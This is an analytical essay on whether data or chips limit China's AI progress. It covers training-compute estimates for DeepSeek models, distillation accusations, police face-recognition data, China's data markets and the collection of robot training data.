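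DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, because it sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. The smaller number is the one that counts. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of such models, gives its training text as 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 180,000 hours on a single Nvidia H800 chip, or the equivalent, for each trillion tokens. The full 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 2.66 million chip-hours, most of the 2.788 million reported for all of training. A lab with 2,000 of these chips would need about 56 days. With twice as much text of the same quality, it would need 111 days or another 2,000 chips. It could also halve the number of active parameters and still finish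 in about 56 days, but a smaller model usually learns less from the same text.

The largest version of Llama 3.1 was trained on almost the same amount of text as DeepSeek-V3, but it uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. By the rule, its training therefore took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 11 times as many as V3's. DeepSeek reported that V3 nevertheless did much better at mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. This is good evidence that clever engineering can make up for a large shortage of compute. Chips still matter, because DeepSeek published its methods and American labs can use them on bigger clusters. DeepSeek also roughly tripled its own training compute for its next step, V4-Pro, which used a little over twice as much text as V3 and a third more active parameters.

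### Substitutes for text

Labs have several alternatives to web pages as training data. One is synthetic data, here meaning text written by a model. Alibaba included some in Qwen3's training set, and it also used an earlier model to extract human-written text from a large volume of PDF-like documents.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo Zero, needs even less recorded text. A language model can attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program scores the attempts. For V4, DeepSeek used this method to train separate expert models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it is not improper when a company does it with its own models.

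Generating synthetic text and having a model attempt a problem hundreds of times both take compute, so these methods largely replace a shortage of text with a greater need for chips.

Distilling a competitor's model is cheaper because the competitor has already paid for most of the computing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that Chinese labs were doing this "at scale", and called it the AI age's mass theft of intellectual property.

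Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, copied answers cannot have replaced pretraining. If each exchange produced 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the total would be 160 billion tokens, or about half of one percent of the text used to train V4-Pro. The copied answers would be useful after pretraining, for teaching an already capable model how a stronger one reasons or writes code. Copying also does little to help a lab take the lead. Toner, Xiao and Ding had compared Chinese labs to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, which describes distillation better than it describes Chinese AI as a whole.

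### Chips as the tighter limit

The evidence suggests that China's shortage of text is less limiting than its shortage of chips. Chinese labs have found substitutes in foreign text, cleaned Chinese text and synthetic text, but all of these use more chips. The Next Web, by contrast, argued that the data shortage could prove as limiting as export controls because, unlike the chip shortage, it had "no hardware workaround". American labs have also gone to some trouble to get text. Anthropic bought millions of printed books and destroyed them to scan them.

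The Chinese government can also act to increase the supply of text. *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) reported that analysts considered language data "more winnable" for China than chips, although they still saw problems with scarcity and quality. The two articles appeared three weeks apart and describe much the same shortage, but one treats it as a fixed limit and the other as a problem the state can address through public investment. The second view seems closer to the truth.

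Chip factories take far longer to build than datasets. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of American production of 6.89 million. He added that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had said publicly that limited access to advanced chips was the major constraint on their ambitions.

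Feith was asking Congress for tighter export controls, so he had reason to choose figures that made chips look decisive. Domestic production also understates how many chips Chinese labs can use. He quoted an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips by the end of 2025, around a third of China's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rented chips in foreign data centres. Still, the smuggling and renting suggest that chips were scarce in China.

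In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan wrote that the shortage of high-end chips might also be delaying DeepSeek-R2, the expected successor to R1. That would fit the formula, which suggests that a lab with enough text but too few chips will release models more slowly.

Feith's change of emphasis shows how far the debate had moved. In *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War*, a New York Times essay from November 2021, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called data "the oil of the 21st century". They wrote that China was winning the contest for it and that the West was barely engaged. In his 2026 testimony, he listed data alongside talent, capital, energy and compute, and said that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". He did not say that he had been wrong about data, and the earlier essay was about espionage and control of foreign companies'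 data as well as AI. His advice has stayed fairly constant. In both years he wanted Washington to do more to keep a strategic resource from Beijing, though that resource was data in 2021 and chips in 2026.

### Lee's own language-model company

In March 2023, Lee founded 01.AI in Beijing to build language models. Although he had earlier forecast a Chinese lead, he later said that without a Chinese version of the technology, the country's businesses and people "would fall way behind". According to its 2024 technical report, *Yi*, the company trained its models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. That total did not include the data on payments and bicycle trips that was central to Lee's 2018 argument.

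01.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion, according to Lee, but it could not buy the most advanced chips. The Wire China reported that he called making do with Chinese-made ones "not fun". In January 2025 Alibaba announced a joint laboratory with 01.AI to develop models for Alibaba's business customers.

Lee still expected China to do well. At a forum in Hong Kong that month, he predicted that 2025 would be the year of AI apps and that Chinese companies would excel at them. He reasoned that Chinese teams had learned to make products that people want, at home and abroad, and that this skill would carry over to AI.

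## Where Chinese data may give a lead in face recognition, factories and robots

Web text gives neither country much of an advantage, because any lab can download it. The strongest remaining argument for a Chinese data advantage is about data that outsiders can't collect, such as police video, factory machine records and the movements of robot arms. China's street cameras and enormous manufacturing base generate a lot of this data.

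### Police video and commercial software

The best evidence comes from face recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether Chinese companies released more commercial software after gaining access to police data. The study matched 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition AI to a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

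Better companies win more police contracts, and every contract also brings money, reputation and contacts, so simply comparing companies with and without these contracts would have been misleading. The economists instead compared companies whose first contracts came from public security agencies, mainly the police, and grouped the contracts by how much video the agency probably had. They called a contract data-rich if, when it was awarded, the prefecture (the level of government below a province) had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They counted cameras per resident because a dense network films the same faces many times, which makes better training data. In total, 387 companies started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

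To measure output, the economists used the industry ministry's register, where Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. They hand-labelled 13,000 products by intended customer, then trained a program to sort the rest. The program was right only about 72 percent of the time, so the counts contain a fair amount of error.

Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2 percent on the level before the contract. It also led to 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 percent. Before the contracts, the two groups of companies had followed similar paths in output. The 95 percent confidence interval for the commercial effect is wide, at roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products, and the estimate at 18 months is too small to distinguish from zero. Companies with data-scarce contracts added about 5.8 commercial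 products over the same three years, so rich data made growth in commercial products about a third larger.

Police work apparently helped commercial products because a company can reuse the data, or an algorithm trained on it. The work could instead have hurt those products by taking up engineers' time. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company that trains a program to match faces across police video can adapt it to follow shoppers through a store. Yang called this "algorithm spillover" in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022).

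The economists also checked other explanations. The result held when they controlled for the contract's value, the prefecture's wealth and the tasks involved, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts from a company's home province, where political connections might matter most. Companies with data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and moving data, so they had probably become better at handling large datasets. Controlling for this barely changed the main estimate.

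This is good evidence that government data helps companies make face-recognition products. It is much weaker evidence that China leads other countries, because the economists compared Chinese companies only with one another. Harvard Magazine said the research found that authoritarian states may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" over liberal democracies in face recognition, but the published paper leaves that as an open question. The economists counted products without measuring how accurate they were or how well they sold, and used camera density as a stand-in for data they could not observe.

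The result also does not carry over easily to other fields. Recognising a shopper is much like recognising a suspect, so the finding is compatible with the critics' view that data is useful mainly for the task it fits. Beraja and colleagues suggested that health records and satellite data might work the same way, but tested neither. Their health care example was a British contract between Amazon and the National Health Service, and democracies hold plenty of health records too.

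### China's attempt to build a market for data

In August 2026, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US congressional commission, applied a similar argument to the whole economy in *The People's Republic of Data*. They argued that public text has become a commodity because leading developers have largely used up the open web. They said the scarce data is now inside companies and institutions, in operating records, private databases and the output of machines and sensors.

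China has been trying to make this data available since April 2020, when its leadership formally made data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The designation committed officials to working out how companies could value, trade and use data, as they already did with land, but it did not itself give anyone new data.

Data exchanges are the most direct attempt. Companies list datasets for sale, and the exchange puts buyers and sellers in touch with specialists who clean the data or check that the sale is legal. The first exchange opened in Guiyang in 2015. Officials have also changed the accounting rules. Under American and international rules, a manufacturer that spends three million yuan organising its machine records would normally record the money as an expense. Since January 2024, Chinese rules have let it record an asset instead, which it may then be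 able to borrow against. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, has worked with 26 ministries to build datasets for particular industries. It counted more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality" data by September 2025, though petabytes measure storage space rather than usefulness.

Much of the evidence in the staff paper suggests that these policies are not working well yet, though the paper is fairly positive about them. Companies made or registered about 20 percent of data deals through official exchanges in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021. The paper puts the whole market at more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) a year, but trading on the largest exchanges at only a few billion. Twenty percent of the market would be more than 40 billion yuan, so the share probably includes many small deals, or deals that companies agreed elsewhere and only registered on an exchange.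 Local governments have published 478,205 open datasets, more than the American government's central site offers, but 85 percent of the data on such platforms was incomplete as of 2023.

The large technology companies have mostly stayed away from the state-run exchanges because they regard their data as a competitive advantage and have been wary of the exchanges since the government's crackdown on the industry in 2020. The purchase and payment data that Lee considered China's great strength are therefore among the data that these policies are least likely to release.

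Companies have made more use of the accounting rules, partly for the wrong reasons. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland stock markets had recorded data assets worth 3.8 billion yuan, or about 28 million each. The rules initially value data at what it cost to produce, so an expensive useless dataset is recorded at a higher value than a cheap useful one. Some companies also sold securities backed by data, which are supposed to repay investors from the data's income. Sales reached 20 billion yuan by May 2026, but most of these securities relied on other income for repayment. In June 2026 regulators stopped approving new ones, partly because local governments' financing companies were using them to get around limits on debt.

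But a factory can train a system on its own records without an exchange. In *Two Loops*, another paper for the Commission, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop like Lee's, with machines in place of app users. A factory installs an AI system, its cameras and sensors record what happens, and engineers use the records to improve the system, which can then do more jobs. Many of these systems are small enough to run on modest hardware, so Luong argues that American limits on advanced chips do little to slow the loop.

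Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection with high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year, a useful but modest amount. The factory benefited from AI, but the loop also requires the new records to improve later systems, preferably in other factories, and the example doesn't cover that. Luong acknowledges a related problem, quoting a founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai who called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

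### What a robot learns from

Both Commission papers name embodied AI, which controls physical machines such as robots, as a field where data from China's factories could give it an advantage. China seems well placed, since its factories installed more industrial robots over the past five years than those of all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. But most of these robots are fixed in place and do a single job, MERICS notes. A welding arm that repeats one movement a million times produces almost identical records, which would be of little use for training a household robot. The number of installed robots therefore overstates how much useful data China has, much as the number of mobile users did in 2018.

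Developers of more general robots want vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce a movement. Each training example is a recording of a robot doing a task, such as putting a steamed bun on a plate. The recording includes video, the position, speed and turning force of the robot's parts at each moment, and a description of what the robot is doing. The model learns to predict the recorded movement from the images and the words, roughly as a language model learns to predict the next token. The web has almost no recordings of this kind.

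People have to produce the data used to train humanoid robots. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a state-funded centre in Wuhan, built for 200 million yuan, where 70 trainers steer 46 robots through household chores by remote control. Other employees watch the video and add a label, such as "extend arm", every few seconds. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that a centre in Beijing also records grip force. The centre's manager said that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data.

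The Wuhan centre produces about 100 usable hours a day. If all 70 trainers work their eight-hour shifts, each usable hour takes five to six hours of work before labelling. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that China had more than 40 state-funded centres, about two dozen of them fully operational. Two dozen centres with Wuhan's output would need more than 11 years to record 10 million hours. Another Beijing base delivered nearly 20,000 hours in its first months and is aiming for a million, according to Yicai Global's *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks*.

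Many centres report "entries" instead of hours, which makes their output almost impossible to compare. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) gave the Wuhan centre's capacity as over a million entries a year, or roughly two minutes per entry at 100 hours a day. China Daily reported that a centre in Henan province collects up to 50,000 entries a day with nearly 70 people. At two minutes per entry, each person would have to record for about 24 hours a day, so Henan's entries must be much shorter.

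Because remote control is so slow, companies have begun filming people instead. Rest of World reported that the online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of footage in two years, partly by paying residents of Suqian to film themselves doing chores. The company also wants another million hours from robots, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence*. JD.com hopes to involve 600,000 people, who would need to record only about 17 hours each. A woman in Shandong told Rest of World that she earned 20 yuan an hour for similar work. At that rate, wages for all 10 million hours would be 200 million yuan, about what the Wuhan centre cost to build.

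Video from head-mounted cameras is cheap partly because it leaves out a lot of information, such as how hard a hand is gripping a cup. Some companies add wrist sensors to recover part of it. Human hands also move differently from robot hands.

### Whether more robot data gives China a lead

Even recordings from real robots are hard to reuse, because a model trained on one robot may not work on another with different joints, sensors or controls. China had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots and more than 330 models in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so a national total of recorded hours adds up many datasets that are hard to use together. Reuse could become easier, as Emirates247 reported that Google DeepMind's models had shown promise in transferring some skills between robots, and the Chinese government is encouraging companies to share data. But easier transfer would help foreign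 companies too, especially where Chinese companies such as AgiBot have published their datasets for anyone to use.

Simulation might make many of the recordings unnecessary. In China Daily's *Chinese startup Galbot accelerates humanoid robotics application* (2025), a founder of the robot company Galbot called the cost of collecting real-world data a critical barrier. The company tries to avoid it by training in simulation. Galbot built a set of simulated hand grasps with Nvidia software, and its competitor Unitree also trains robots with Nvidia's tools, according to MERICS. Part of China's robot industry therefore depends on an American supplier, which weakens Luong's argument that the loop can run independently of American controls. The founder of another simulation company told Emirates247 that a breakthrough might need hundreds of millions or even trillions of hours of data. He was promoting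 his own product, but if he is right, JD.com's 10 million hours are a small fraction of what is needed.

American companies are also collecting data. Tesla has explored training its Optimus robot on videos of people, and the start-up 1X wants to put robots in homes, where people would partly control them remotely while the robots learn. Others pay workers in developing countries to record themselves, because American labour costs too much. Xiong writes in the newsletter *Data Hunger* that the American company Scale AI has collected 100,000 hours of video. JD.com aims to collect a hundred times as much.

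China's advantage here is mostly in cost and organisation, and American companies can pay to reduce it. Access to workplaces may be harder to buy. Rai (2026), in *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human*, reported that China was sending thousands of humanoids to places such as logistics hubs and battery factories, faster than the United States. Some households are also willing to let robots in. One man in Beijing paid 149 yuan for a three-hour visit from a robot, which collected data while it took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing. He told Rest of World that he didn't mind it recording his home. Factory owners can be less willing because they worry that the equipment will slow down their workers.

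An analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis told Rest of World that China led in robot hardware and data, while the United States led in top researchers and robot models. MERICS also considers American companies ahead in robot models. A lead in data should eventually make China's robots more capable, but so far they can't do much. China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but fewer than 5 percent could do practical work on a production line, according to the manager of the Beijing training centre. He blamed a shortage of good data, though he may have an interest in that explanation because his centre produces such data.

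More recordings may solve the problem, as more text did for language models. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that there was not yet enough evidence that remote-control recordings and first-person video could produce robots that work in any setting. He called the idea "very unproven", though not "super-crazy". The centres have at least given robot makers some customers. Analysts at Bernstein estimated that data collection accounted for about a fifth of the more than 20,000 humanoids shipped in China in 2025.
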